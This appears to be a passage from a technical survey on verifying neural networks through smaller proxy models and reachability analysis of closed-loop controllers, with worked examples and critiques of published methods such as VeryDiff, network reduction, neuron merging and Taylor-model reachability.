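*ReluDiff* (2020), by Paulsen, Wang and Wang, introduced a method called differential verification, which tracks the difference itself through the layers. Two identical networks were its litmus test. The calculation goes as follows:

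1. At the input, the difference is 0.
2. At a layer with weights W in f and V in g, the difference between the weighted sums is Wz − Vw = W(z − w) + (W − V)w, where z and w are the values that enter the layer in the two networks. Any difference between the biases is added to this. Both terms are small if the earlier differences and the changes to the weights are small.
3. At a pair of ReLU neurons that are both on, the difference stays the same. If both are off, it becomes 0. Otherwise, it lies between 0 and its value before the ReLU, because a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart or reverses their order.

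Suppose the first neuron of the small network changes from ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to ReLU(x₁ + 0.9x₂). The inputs to this neuron differ by 0.1x₂, which is at most 0.1 in absolute value. The ReLU can't increase the difference, and the other neuron hasn't changed, so ρ ≤ 0.1 without any splitting. This bound is exact, since the input (1, 1) gives 2 in one network and 1.9 in the other. A zonotope for the merged network would give only the weaker bound ρ ≤ 2.05.

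ReluDiff also chooses its splits by their effect on the difference between the networks rather than on the outputs. Its successor, *NeuroDiff* (2020), uses tighter approximations for the ReLU step. Teuber and colleagues extended the idea to zonotopes in their tool VeryDiff, which computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference.

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff by comparing ACAS Xu networks and digit classifiers with pruned versions, some of which were also retrained. On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff proved 150 pairs equivalent up to a given ε, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, and was a median of 15 times faster on the problems both tools solved. On the digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 352 pairs equivalent, compared with 175, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 against 62. VeryDiff splits only the input set, so Teuber and colleagues do not claim it is complete.

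The method pairs up layers, so it needs two networks of equal depth. The proxy can be narrower, because the program can fill the missing neurons with zeros. But a proxy with two hidden layers, like those Xiang and Shao used for ACAS Xu, has no layers to pair with most of the original's. Teuber and colleagues also expect the method's advantage to shrink as the two networks' weights differ more. The proxies whose errors are easiest to bound are therefore those most like the original, which usually save the least time.

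Differential verification also does not help prove that two classifiers always choose the same label. Near the border between two labels, even a tiny difference between the networks' outputs can change the choice, so a bound on that difference does not rule out disagreement. In the reported experiments, differential verification made such proofs slower.

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the same label only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. Confidence is the softmax output, so a confidence of δ implies that the highest score exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9 this margin is about 2.2, which allows the two networks' scores to differ somewhat without changing the label. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

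### Bounding the difference from a grid

Another approach bounds the error without analysing the neurons. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Ld. A program can therefore evaluate f − g on a grid and use the Lipschitz constant of f − g to bound the error between grid points. ReachNN, one of the tools that Fan, Huang and colleagues use in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, works in a similar way with a polynomial as the proxy.

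For the small network, multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gives a Lipschitz constant of 2. The proxy x₁ + 0.5 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the constant of f − g is at most 3. We divide the square into 400 cells with sides of 0.1 and evaluate both functions at each centre. The largest difference at a centre is 0.45, and no point is more than 0.071 from a centre. The error is therefore at most 0.45 + 3 × 0.071, or about 0.66, which proves y ≤ 2.17.

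As with input splitting, the computation this method needs grows quickly with the number of inputs, but it doesn't depend on the number of unstable neurons. Multiplying norms also tends to overestimate the constant badly in deep networks, which then requires a finer grid.

### Training a proxy with a smaller error

If ρ is too large, the proxy can also be retrained. Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2024) used distillation to reduce the error bound of an existing proxy.

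Their procedure computes ρ and collects the inputs on which the difference exceeds a threshold. It then corrects the training targets for those inputs and retrains the student. It repeats these steps until the error bound falls below the threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on one randomly generated network with two inputs, two outputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The student had two hidden layers of 5 neurons. With both inputs in [0, 0.5], retraining reduced the error bound by about 36%, from 0.10714 to 0.068976. A single small random network is little evidence that the method works on larger trained ones. They also report no running times, so it is unclear whether the better proxy would save enough time to make up for training it and computing ρ at least twice.

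They argue that distillation reduces ρ because its training objective is approximately the squared difference between the outputs. But training minimises the average error, which can be small even when ρ, the maximum error, is large. For example, the spike network from the first section outputs 0 everywhere except on an interval of length 0.0004, where it rises to 2. A proxy that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of about 0.0005, but its ρ is 2. The procedure is sound only because it recomputes the error bound after retraining, which requires analysing the merged network again each time.

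### LinearizeNN, where the error is the property

Sometimes the verifier has to prove a bound on the proxy's error. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak proposed a set of such problems, LinearizeNN, which Ladner and colleagues describe in their competition report. The original network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its first part generates a camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Its second part computes the steering from that image. The whole network has about 203,000 parameters.

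The proxy is a set of linear models, each for its own region of the input space. For each region, the verifier must prove that

Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u,

where Ax + b is the linear model and l and u are the lower and upper limits of its error. Once it has proved this, an analysis of the aircraft can replace the network with the linear model plus an uncertain term between l and u.

The competition's older file format could not express output limits that depend on the input. Arjomandbigdeli and Bak therefore added a connection that carries the inputs directly to the output, followed by a linear layer that computes the formula. The result is in effect a merged network whose proxy part is a single linear layer. The set contains 60 problems on 10 such networks, with an average time limit of 15 minutes.

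Smaller regions allow more accurate linear models, but a smaller error does not always give a tighter enclosure. On the quarter of the small network's square where both inputs lie in [0, 1], the model 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25 has an error of at most 0.25, half that of x₁ + 0.5. But it reaches 2.25 at (1, 1), so the transfer rule limits y only to 2.5, while the less accurate model limits it to 2. A proof depends on the proxy's largest output plus its error. Some proxies need no separate error calculation because their construction guarantees that they enclose the original.

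### Deploying the smaller network instead

All of these methods assume that the original network stays in service. If engineers instead replace it with the small network, they can verify the small network directly and need no error bound.

Fan and colleagues took this approach for a simulated car that has to reach a target without hitting a wall or an obstacle. The original controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and a Lipschitz constant of about 244. ReachNN ran on it for 13 hours and returned "unknown" because its enclosure grew large enough to overlap an obstacle. The car drove safely in simulations with this controller.

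They then trained student networks of the same size to imitate the controller while keeping the Lipschitz constant low. Training used only the controller's outputs for sampled states, so it did not need the original training data. When reducing the imitation error and lowering the constant required conflicting changes to the weights, the algorithm first reduced the error to a set tolerance and then worked on lowering the constant.

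| Controller | Lipschitz constant | ReachNN's result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 244.3 | Unknown | 13 hours |
| First student | 100.0 | Unknown | 13,765 s |
| Second student | 13.1 | Proved | 4,657 s |

The students have as many neurons as the original, so the gain comes entirely from the lower constant. The gain also depends on the verifier. In a separate example with a simpler system, ReachNN slowed sharply as the constant rose, but Sherlock, another tool, took 6 seconds on each of three ReLU controllers with constants from 8.3 to 93.6.

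The proof for the second student gives no guarantee for a car that still runs the original controller. The student turns more slowly and passes closer to the obstacle than the original does. Its training kept the imitation error low on sampled states, which gives no upper limit on ρ.

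## Proxy models that enclose the original by construction

Bounding a proxy's error usually requires analysing a network that contains the whole original. A program can avoid this by building the proxy from the original in steps that either preserve the outputs or change them only in a known way. A proof about the proxy then carries over to the original without a separate calculation of the error bound ρ.

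### Folding away stable neurons

A program can delete the ReLU neurons that are off for every input in the input set and merge the ones that are always on into the neighbouring layers. The reduced network has exactly the same outputs as the original over the input set.

Take the small network with x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5]. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range from 0 to 1.5, so neither neuron ever switches off, and

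y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁.

The outputs fill [1, 2], which proves y ≤ 2.5 without any splitting. The formula holds only where both neurons are active. At (−1, 0) it gives −2, but the network outputs 0.

Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, made this a preparatory step for other verifiers:

1. CROWN computes limits on the input of every neuron. Loose limits can make a stable neuron look unstable, but the program then simply keeps it, so the result is still exact.
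2. The program deletes the neurons that are always off.
3. It replaces the always-on neurons of a layer with new ones, one for each neuron in the next layer. Each new neuron computes the total that the old ones sent to that neuron.
4. If this total can be negative, the program adds a constant that keeps the new neuron on and subtracts it again in the next layer.

If the small network computed h₁ − h₂ instead of h₁ + h₂, the total over the same box would be 2x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1. The new neuron would be ReLU(2x₂ + 1), and the output layer would subtract 1. The program starts with the last hidden layer because the output layer is small. In a classifier with ten labels, it replaces hundreds of always-on neurons in the last hidden layer with ten.

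Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 12 image classifiers with 1,536 to 286,820 ReLU neurons. The reduced networks were 10.6 times smaller on average. The largest classifier shrank to about 7,200 neurons in 3.5 seconds, while the smallest shrank only to about 990. They then ran 2023 versions of three verifiers on the original and reduced networks: α,β-CROWN, the complete verifier VeriNet, and PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that bounds several neurons jointly.

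| Verifier | Properties | Proved on the originals | Proved on the reduced networks | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 359 | 335 | 346 | 1.52 |
| VeriNet | 237 | 81 | 102 | 1.65 |
| PRIMA | 359 | 61 | 98 | 1.99 |

The speed-ups are much smaller than the reduction in size, probably because the reduced networks keep every unstable neuron. Zhong and colleagues also note that these networks use fully connected layers, which can run more slowly than the convolutions they replace. For VeriNet, 18 of the 21 additional proofs came from two networks that it could not read before the reduction.

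The program has to repeat the reduction for each input set, because a neuron that is stable over one set may be unstable over another.

### Merging neurons in one direction

Shrinking a network further requires some over-approximation. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons so that the small network's output is never below the original's. Proving y ≤ c for the small network therefore proves it for the original. They convert many other properties to this form by adding a few neurons.

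Suppose two neurons in a layer are merged into one, and raising either of the originals raises the output. The merged neuron takes the larger of their two weights for each incoming connection and the sum of their weights for each outgoing one. If the layer's inputs are never negative, the merged neuron's value is at least as large as that of either original, so merging them never lowers the output.

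A neuron can also raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so the program first splits each neuron into as many as four copies, sorted by the sign of their outgoing weights and their effect on the output. It merges only copies of the same type. For copies that lower the output when their values increase, it takes the smaller incoming weights. Splitting can quadruple the network's size, but merging can then leave as few as four neurons per layer.

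Consider this example, adapted from theirs, with both inputs in [0, 1]:

y = 4·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 4·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Its largest output is 28, at (1, 0). The largest weights are 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so merging all three neurons gives 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), which reaches 48. To prove y ≤ 40, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It verifies the merged network and finds the counterexample (1, 0), where the output is 48.
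2. It runs the original on (1, 0). The output is 28, so the counterexample is spurious.
3. It splits one neuron off from the merged one. For each neuron, it multiplies the difference in value at (1, 0) by the difference in incoming weight. The scores are 9, 0 and 4, so it splits off the first neuron.
4. It verifies 4·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). This reaches at most 36, which proves the property with two neurons instead of three.

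The scoring rule is a heuristic, and splitting off the middle neuron instead would have given a tighter limit of 32. The loop, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, always ends if each verifier call ends, because after enough splits no merged neurons are left.

Merging neurons this way is guaranteed to give an over-approximation only when their inputs are nonnegative. Hidden layers after the first always meet this condition, but the first may not. Over the full square, merging the small network's two neurons gives 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is 0 at (1, −1), where the original outputs 2. Elboher and colleagues state their lemma for every input, which is wrong without this condition. Shifting both inputs by 1 makes them nonnegative, and the merged network becomes 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2). This is a valid upper bound, but it reaches 8 when the true maximum is 2.

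Elboher and colleagues added merging to the verifier Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu with a limit of 20 hours per problem. On 90 problems from the system's specification, Marabou solved 58 with merging and 35 without. On the problems that both versions solved, merging cut the median time from 63,671 to 1,045 seconds. But the merged networks on which it succeeded averaged 385 neurons, more than the 310 in the original, because the method splits neurons before merging them. On 900 robustness problems, merging cut the median time from 15 to 0.026 seconds, but Marabou solved 805 with it and 893 without. Current verifiers solve ACAS Xu problems in seconds, so these speed-ups would probably be much smaller today.

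### Interval weights and bisimulation

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges neurons without sorting them by their effect on the output. Each connection of a merged neuron gets a weight interval from the smallest to the largest weight in the group. The merged neuron represents the group's average value, so its outgoing weights must also be multiplied by the group's size. Without this factor, the enclosure can fail. If two neurons each output 1 and feed the output with weight 1, the network outputs 2, but a single merged neuron with weight 1 gives only 1.

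For the small network, the result is

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ + wx₂), with w anywhere in [−1, 1].

The proxy's outputs span [0, 4], the same range that interval arithmetic gives. Unlike one-directional merging, the proxy bounds the original network from below as well as from above.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal pass the merged network to a mixed-integer solver, but their encoding is correct only for nonnegative inputs. At the input (1, −1), it requires the merged neuron's value to be at least 2 and at most 0, so the solver would discard an input that is valid for the original network. For negative inputs, the encoding needs to swap the lower and upper weights.

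They tested the trade-off between proxy size and tightness on an ACAS Xu network, randomly grouping its neurons to build proxies with 2 to 32 merged neurons and trying 30 groupings for each size. Larger proxies gave tighter upper bounds on the output, with most of the improvement coming from the first few increases in size, but the solver's running time rose steeply. The solver never finished on the unmerged network. Even with only two merged neurons, the bound varied by a factor of two depending on the grouping, so the choice of grouping matters as well as the proxy's size.

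Merging can also preserve the network's output exactly for every input. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) merges neurons that have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total weight from each merged group in the previous layer. Suppose two neurons always have the same value v. A neuron that receives them with weights 1 and 3 gets 4v, and so does one with weights 2 and 2, so these two can be merged if their biases and activation functions also match. The algorithm starts with large groups and splits them until all the conditions hold, which gives the smallest network this kind of merging can produce. Trained weights rarely match so exactly, and as Prabhakar notes, many networks would hardly shrink.

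An approximate version allows biases and total weights to differ by up to δ and gives a formula for the resulting error. The small network's neurons have weights 1 and −1 for x₂, so merging them requires δ = 2. The result, 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂), has a true error of 2, but the formula gives 50. The calculated error grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the formula is probably useless for deep networks unless δ is tiny. The printed theorem also mistakenly has 2/a where the derivation gives 2a. For the small network a is 2, and the printed formula would give an error of 0.

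| Proxy | Relation to the original | Small network over the full square |
|---|---|---|
| Stable neurons folded | Equal over the input set | No stable neurons, so no reduction |
| One-directional merging | Never below the original | At most 8 |
| Interval weights | Contains the original's output | [0, 4] |
| Exact bisimulation | Equal for every input | No neurons to merge |
| Approximate bisimulation | Within a calculated distance | Calculated distance 50, true error 2 |

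On such a small network, none of these proxies helps prove y ≤ 2.5. Merging helps only when a large network has many similar neurons and the property holds with enough margin to absorb the extra error.

### Simpler models of dynamical systems

A proxy can also replace a physical system. Suppose a system's state x changes at the rate f(x). If f is nonlinear, reachable sets are hard to compute. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, replace f with a ReLU network N and an uncertain term d:

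dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is a proved bound on ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ over a region of states, so within that region d can always equal the difference between the true rate and N(x). Every trajectory of the original within the region is therefore also a trajectory of the proxy, and if the proxy is safe, so is the original. The proxy's trajectories already include the effect of the accumulated error, so the verifier does not have to add it at the end.

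The program trains N on sampled states, and a solver searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds ε. If the solver finds one, the program adds it and nearby states to the training samples and trains again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the proxy is ready. Because N is piecewise affine, the proxy is a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between finitely many modes, each with linear equations. SpaceEx, a reachability tool for such models, then computes the reachable states.

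Suppose x starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate x², with [0, 1] as the region. After half a unit of time, x is 2/3. A proxy with no ReLU neurons, x − 0.125 with ε = 0.125, places x between 0.66 and 0.82. With one neuron, the proxy 0.5x + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.03125 with ε = 0.03125 places x between 0.64 and 0.69. The enclosure is less than a third as wide, but the verifier has two modes to handle.

Abate and colleagues compared neural abstractions with Flow*, a tool that approximates nonlinear systems with polynomials, on six models. Flow* was faster on two of them, taking 1.3 seconds instead of 215 on a jet engine and 62 instead of 219 on a steam governor. On a third, the Flow* enclosure grew without limit, but the neural abstraction proved safety in 308 seconds. Flow* could not handle the other three, whose rates of change become infinitely steep at some states, as √x does at 0. The neural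 abstractions proved them safe in 19 to 59 seconds. The networks had only 10 to 28 neurons and at most 32 modes. Proving the error limit took most of the time, and Abate and colleagues expect difficulty with more state variables.

Engineers often use order reduction to replace a large linear system with a smaller one that has nearly the same outputs. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) made this a sound step in verification in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*. They use balanced truncation, which rewrites the state in new coordinates, ranks the coordinates by how strongly the inputs affect them and how strongly they affect the outputs, and drops the lowest-ranked ones.

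The error bound for each output is the sum of one bound for the effect of the starting state and another for the effect of the inputs. The input bound is a weighted sum over the coordinates that the proxy model drops, so dropping more of them makes it larger. Both bounds are computed from the system's matrices and the sets of starting states and inputs, and they hold for all time if the system is stable. An earlier method simulated every corner of the set of starting states, which is impossible for a 100-dimensional box.

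The verifier then tightens the safety property by the error. Suppose the property is y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 10 and the error limits are 0.5 for y₁ and 0.1 for y₂. The reduced system must keep the sum below 10 − 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 9.3. If one of its trajectories exceeds 10.7, the original is unsafe. If the largest sum falls between these values, the result is unknown, and the program can try again with more coordinates. Tran and colleagues found that they could reduce systems with about a thousand state variables to tens and still prove or disprove the properties they tested.

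### A proof in two parts

A safety proof for a proxy does not carry over to the original if a bug in the program produced a proxy that does not enclose the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore propose two separate proofs that an independent program can check. One shows that the proxy is safe, and the other shows that if the proxy is safe, so is the original. The two proofs can come from different tools.

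In their design, Marabou proves the abstract network safe. CORA builds that network by removing neurons with similar ranges and adding an interval to the next layer's bias that covers everything they could have contributed. For the small network, CORA could remove h₂, which always lies in [0, 2]. The abstract network is then y = h₁ + b, where b can be any number in [0, 2]. To prove y ≤ 5, the program needs to show that

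- h₂ never leaves [0, 2] over the square, so the original's output is always among those the abstract network allows, and
- h₁ + b never exceeds 5, which holds because each is at most 2.

In a deeper network, the program repeats the first argument for each layer from which it removed neurons. Marabou does not directly accept intervals as biases, so the program writes each interval as a pair of inequalities or as an extra input with a limited range.

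An error in the paper's worked example shows why the abstraction needs a proof. The removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but the version written for Marabou uses −0.05 to 0.45, which is the range of the output itself. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original network outputs 0.2, but this abstract network allows only values from 0.65 to 1.15. A checker that recomputed the interval from the weights and ranges would reject this version.

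The program can use any fast verifier while it refines the abstract network, and it attempts the two proofs only once that verifier reports the network is safe. If either proof fails, the program refines the network and tries again. Marabou's proofs grow with the number of splits, so Elboher, Isac and colleagues expect smaller networks to give shorter proofs. They describe the framework as work in progress and have not yet measured proof sizes or running times.

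## Networks that control a physical system

The ACAS Xu properties in the earlier sections each concern a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a cycle in which the network gives advice, the aircraft move, and their new positions become the network's next inputs. This is a control loop, in which a controller repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and acts on it. To prove that a control loop is safe, a verifier has to follow the reachable set through time.

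### One step of the loop

Engineers usually describe the physical system with an equation dx/dt = f(x, u). Here x is the state, such as positions and speeds, u is the control, such as an acceleration command, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. A digital controller reads the state only at certain sampling times, computes u from the measurements, and holds that value until the next sample.

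The analysis starts from a set of possible starting states and repeats these steps:

1. Enclose the measurements that the controller can receive from the current set of states. This requires a formula for the sensors. Camera images have no exact formula, so researchers usually bound the errors of image-based controllers statistically.
2. Enclose the network's outputs for these measurements, with any of the methods for single networks.
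3. Enclose the motion until the next sample, for every state and every control value in the two enclosures.
4. Take the set of states at the next sampling time and return to step 1.

The reachable tube is the set of all states the system can be in at any moment of a time interval. If an enclosure of the tube does not overlap the unsafe set, the loop is safe for that interval. Checking only the sampled moments is not enough, because a car that moves at 30 metres per second and samples once a second could pass through an obstacle between two samples.

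Step 3 is older than neural network verification, and many tools do it with Picard iteration. Suppose dx/dt = x and x starts at 1. To enclose x up to time 0.1, a program guesses a polynomial, here 1 + t, and an interval for its error, say [0, 0.01]. It substitutes this guess into the right-hand side of the equation and integrates, which gives 1 + t plus an error between 0 and 0.006. This error lies inside the guessed interval, which proves that the enclosure contains the true solution. At time 0.1, x is therefore between 1.1 and 1.106, and the exact value is about 1.105. If the new error does not fit inside the guessed interval, the program tries a larger interval.

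ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, compares tools for verifying closed-loop systems. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes ten benchmark problems and three participating tools: CORA, JuliaReach and NNV. One benchmark runs VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, in a closed loop. After most kinds of advice, the pilot may choose among several accelerations. The verifier has to show for every choice that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten steps.

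### How enclosure errors grow

The small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can serve as a controller for a system in which x₁ decreases at the rate y and x₂ stays constant. The controller samples every 0.25 time units, so one step changes x₁ to x₁ − 0.25y. Both states start in [−1, 1].

The network outputs values from 0 to 2. A program that uses only this range loses the dependence between state and control, and it puts x₁ in [−1.5, 1] after one step. The limit −1.5 comes from combining x₁ = −1 with y = 2, which never happens in the loop because the network outputs 0 when x₁ = −1 and outputs 2 only when x₁ = 1. The error carries into the next step, and the lower limit falls by another 0.5 each time.

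The proxy x₁ + 0.5, whose error bound over the square is 0.5, keeps this dependence. One step becomes

x₁ − 0.25(x₁ + 0.5 + e) = 0.75x₁ − 0.125 − 0.25e, with e in [−0.5, 0.5],

which lies in [−1, 0.75].

| Control used in the analysis | x₁ after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact network | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.25] | [−1, 0.001] |
| Output range only | [−1.5, 1] | [−2, 1] | [−6, 1] |
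| x₁ + 0.5 with error ±0.5 | [−1, 0.75] | [−1, 0.56] | [−1, 0.06] |

Errors also grow when a program encloses a set in a shape that does not fit it. If a system turns a square by 45 degrees and the program puts the result in an upright box, the sides of the box are √2 times as long as those of the square. After eight such steps they are 16 times as long, although the true set has not grown. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

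### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains its error. The proxy x₁ + 0.5 with an error of ±0.5 is a Taylor model of degree 1. Programs can add, multiply and integrate Taylor models, so they can use this one representation to track dependence on the starting state through both the controller and the physical system.

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) computes a new Taylor model of the controller at every step. The program evaluates the network at sample points in the current set and fits a polynomial to the results. To bound the error, it approximates the polynomial by linear pieces within a known tolerance, and a mixed-integer solver finds the largest difference between the network and these pieces. The sum of the tolerance and this difference bounds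 the polynomial's error, and the polynomial with this bound replaces the network for that step.

On a small set, the polynomial fitted to a network can be very simple. For example, one controller with 300 neurons steadies a cart with a rotating weight. On a box with sides of 0.1, the polynomial fitted to this controller was almost linear, with all quadratic coefficients below 0.001, and its error was at most 0.018.

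Dutta and colleagues compared this method with one that passes only the output range to the physical system. On the cart with a smaller starting box, the range method failed after two control steps because its enclosure had grown too large, while the Taylor models completed all 20. The range method failed on all ten benchmark loops. The Taylor models took less than a minute on nine of them and 18 minutes on the other. Dutta and colleagues note that a large starting set makes the polynomial's error large or requires a higher degree, and that the enclosure can still grow too large if nearby trajectories move apart.

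### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope extends a zonotope by allowing products of its coefficients. For example, it can exactly describe the curve of points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1, while an ordinary zonotope can only enclose the curve in a larger area. The polynomial zonotope keeps the dependence between the coordinates because both use the same coefficient a. CORA analyses control loops with polynomial zonotopes, while JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the motion and ordinary zonotopes for the network.

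If the system and the controller contain only sums and products, polynomial zonotopes can represent their outputs without approximation, apart from the simplifications that limit the size of the representation. Other functions, such as sigmoids, must be approximated by a polynomial with an error interval. Most tools take this polynomial from a Taylor expansion, which is most accurate near one point. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that this limits how wide a set the tools can handle.

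One example is the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. Its Taylor series around 0 converges only up to a distance of 0.2, so raising the degree makes the polynomial less accurate on the rest of the interval. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the function's true range. Chebyshev polynomials spread their accuracy over the whole interval, and their enclosure is only 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

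The same limit applies to the smooth switches that some controllers use to blend two modes of operation. As the degree rises, the widest set that Taylor expansions around the switching point can handle approaches πτ on either side, where τ measures how gradual the switch is. For τ = 0.1, this is about 0.31. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, and Xie and Alanwar used them to prove properties of control loops that they could not settle with Taylor expansions. Their proofs cover the step-by-step formula that a simulator would use. Covering the continuous motion would also require accounting for the formula's integration error and enclosing the states between steps.

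### Faster enclosures and learned physics

Some earlier tools combine Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds but pass a plain box from one to the other, which discards the dependence. DiffReach, the tool in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026), avoids this step. It restricts Taylor models to simple forms that fit in fixed-size matrices. It also makes CROWN use the same slope for its upper and lower lines, so CROWN's result is again a Taylor model. The tool can then run many analyses at once on a GPU.

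Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on six simulated quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, a system with 72 state variables. Enclosing the reachable states over 100 steps took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor with 12 variables. In the position coordinates, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. Because simulated runs miss some reachable states, the true excess is probably smaller.

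Verification remains difficult over long time horizons. When Shen and Chou analyzed a quadrotor flown by a neural controller for up to five times longer than in their main tests, 42% of the enclosures grew without limit. Splitting the starting set reduced this to 24%.

DiffReach is fast enough to use during training and operation. Shen and Chou add the size of the reachable sets to the training objective, which produces controllers with tighter enclosures but slightly worse performance. In their experiments with a robot that pushes an object, the model of the motion is also a trained network. The guarantee covers this learned model, and it covers the real robot only if the model's error is also bounded.

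### Backward reachability

Forward analysis computes where the system can go from a set of starting states. Backward analysis starts from a target set, usually the unsafe states, and computes which starting states lead there. The system is safe if this set contains none of its actual starting states. As with forward analysis, an over-approximation of the set is enough to prove safety.

Suppose the small loop is unsafe if x₁ ≥ 0.4 after one step. If |x₂| is at most x₁, the step halves x₁, so the backward set includes every such state with x₁ ≥ 0.8. If |x₂| is larger than x₁, the controller pushes harder and the condition becomes x₁ ≥ (1.6 + |x₂|)/3, which is about 0.87 at |x₂| = 1. An engineer can check any starting set in the square against this backward set without repeating the analysis.

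*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* shows how to compute forward and backward reachable sets exactly when the physical model and the controller are ReLU networks with memory. The method represents all pairs (starting state, state after t steps) as a hybrid zonotope. Restricting the starting states in these pairs gives the forward set, and restricting the final states gives the backward set. The representation grows with every time step, so the method ranks the unstable neurons by the area of their triangle relaxation, keeps a fixed number exact and relaxes the others.

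### Guarantees without a time limit

A reachable tube covers only the time for which a program has computed it. An invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside, can remove this limit. In the small loop, for example, the proxy analysis maps the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] into [−1, 0.75] × [−1, 1], which lies inside the square. The same argument applies to every later step, so a state that starts in the square is still there at every sample. It also stays there between samples, because x₁ moves in a straight line from one value to the next. The output range alone gives [−1.5, 1], which extends below −1, so it does not prove that the square is invariant.

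Control engineers also use functions of the state as certificates. A Lyapunov function is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step, so the system must settle towards the resting state. A barrier function is nonnegative only on a set of safe states, and a condition on its rate of change prevents it from falling below zero. A system that starts where the function is nonnegative therefore stays in the safe set.

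Li and colleagues explain how to check such certificates with α,β-CROWN. The program combines the physical model, the controller and V into one function, V(next state) − V(x), and proves that it is negative over a region of states. Near the resting state the difference approaches zero, so their example allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Since the proof covers a single step from every state in the region, errors do not accumulate over time. The hard part is finding a suitable V, which researchers often train together with the controller.

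### A smaller controller in the loop

The verifier must compute a new enclosure of the network's outputs at every control step, so a smaller controller can save time at each one. At each step, Xiang and Shao apply the transfer rule to a proxy of the controller and pass the extended set to the tool that encloses the system's motion.

Xiang and Shao tested the method on adaptive cruise control. A car follows another car that suddenly brakes, and the network has to keep a safe distance of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the following car's speed. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and samples every 0.01 seconds. They replaced it with a network of two layers of 5 neurons, for which they computed an error bound of ρ = 1.0234. The analysis covered 300 steps (3 seconds). They used CORA to enclose the cars' motion and a simulation-guided interval method from *Reachable Set Estimation for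 Neural Network Control Systems* to enclose the network outputs.

The analysis took 12.355 seconds with the original controller and 1.099 seconds with the proxy, a saving of about 11.3 seconds per run. The table leaves out the time to compute ρ. If that took a minute, for example, the proxy would save time overall from the sixth run onwards.

The experiment used the halved radius ρ/2, which the section on error bounds showed to be wrong. The mistake hardly affects the running time, but it means that the method does not prove the printed enclosure. A constant acceleration error of 1.0234 would shift the car by about 3.3 metres in 3 seconds, and half that error by 1.7 metres, if drag and further corrections by the controller are ignored. The cars start at least 83 metres apart and the required distance is about 52 metres, so the car may well be safe. In Xiang and Shao's plot, the tube from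 the proxy also contains the tube from the original controller, which would make it a valid enclosure in this case. But checking this requires running the original analysis too, so the proxy would save no time.

### Where the error bound has to hold

An error bound is valid only for the input set it was computed over, but the inputs in a control loop change at every step. Xiang and Shao's algorithm treats the bound ρ as a fixed number and never checks that the measurements stay inside the set where ρ is valid.

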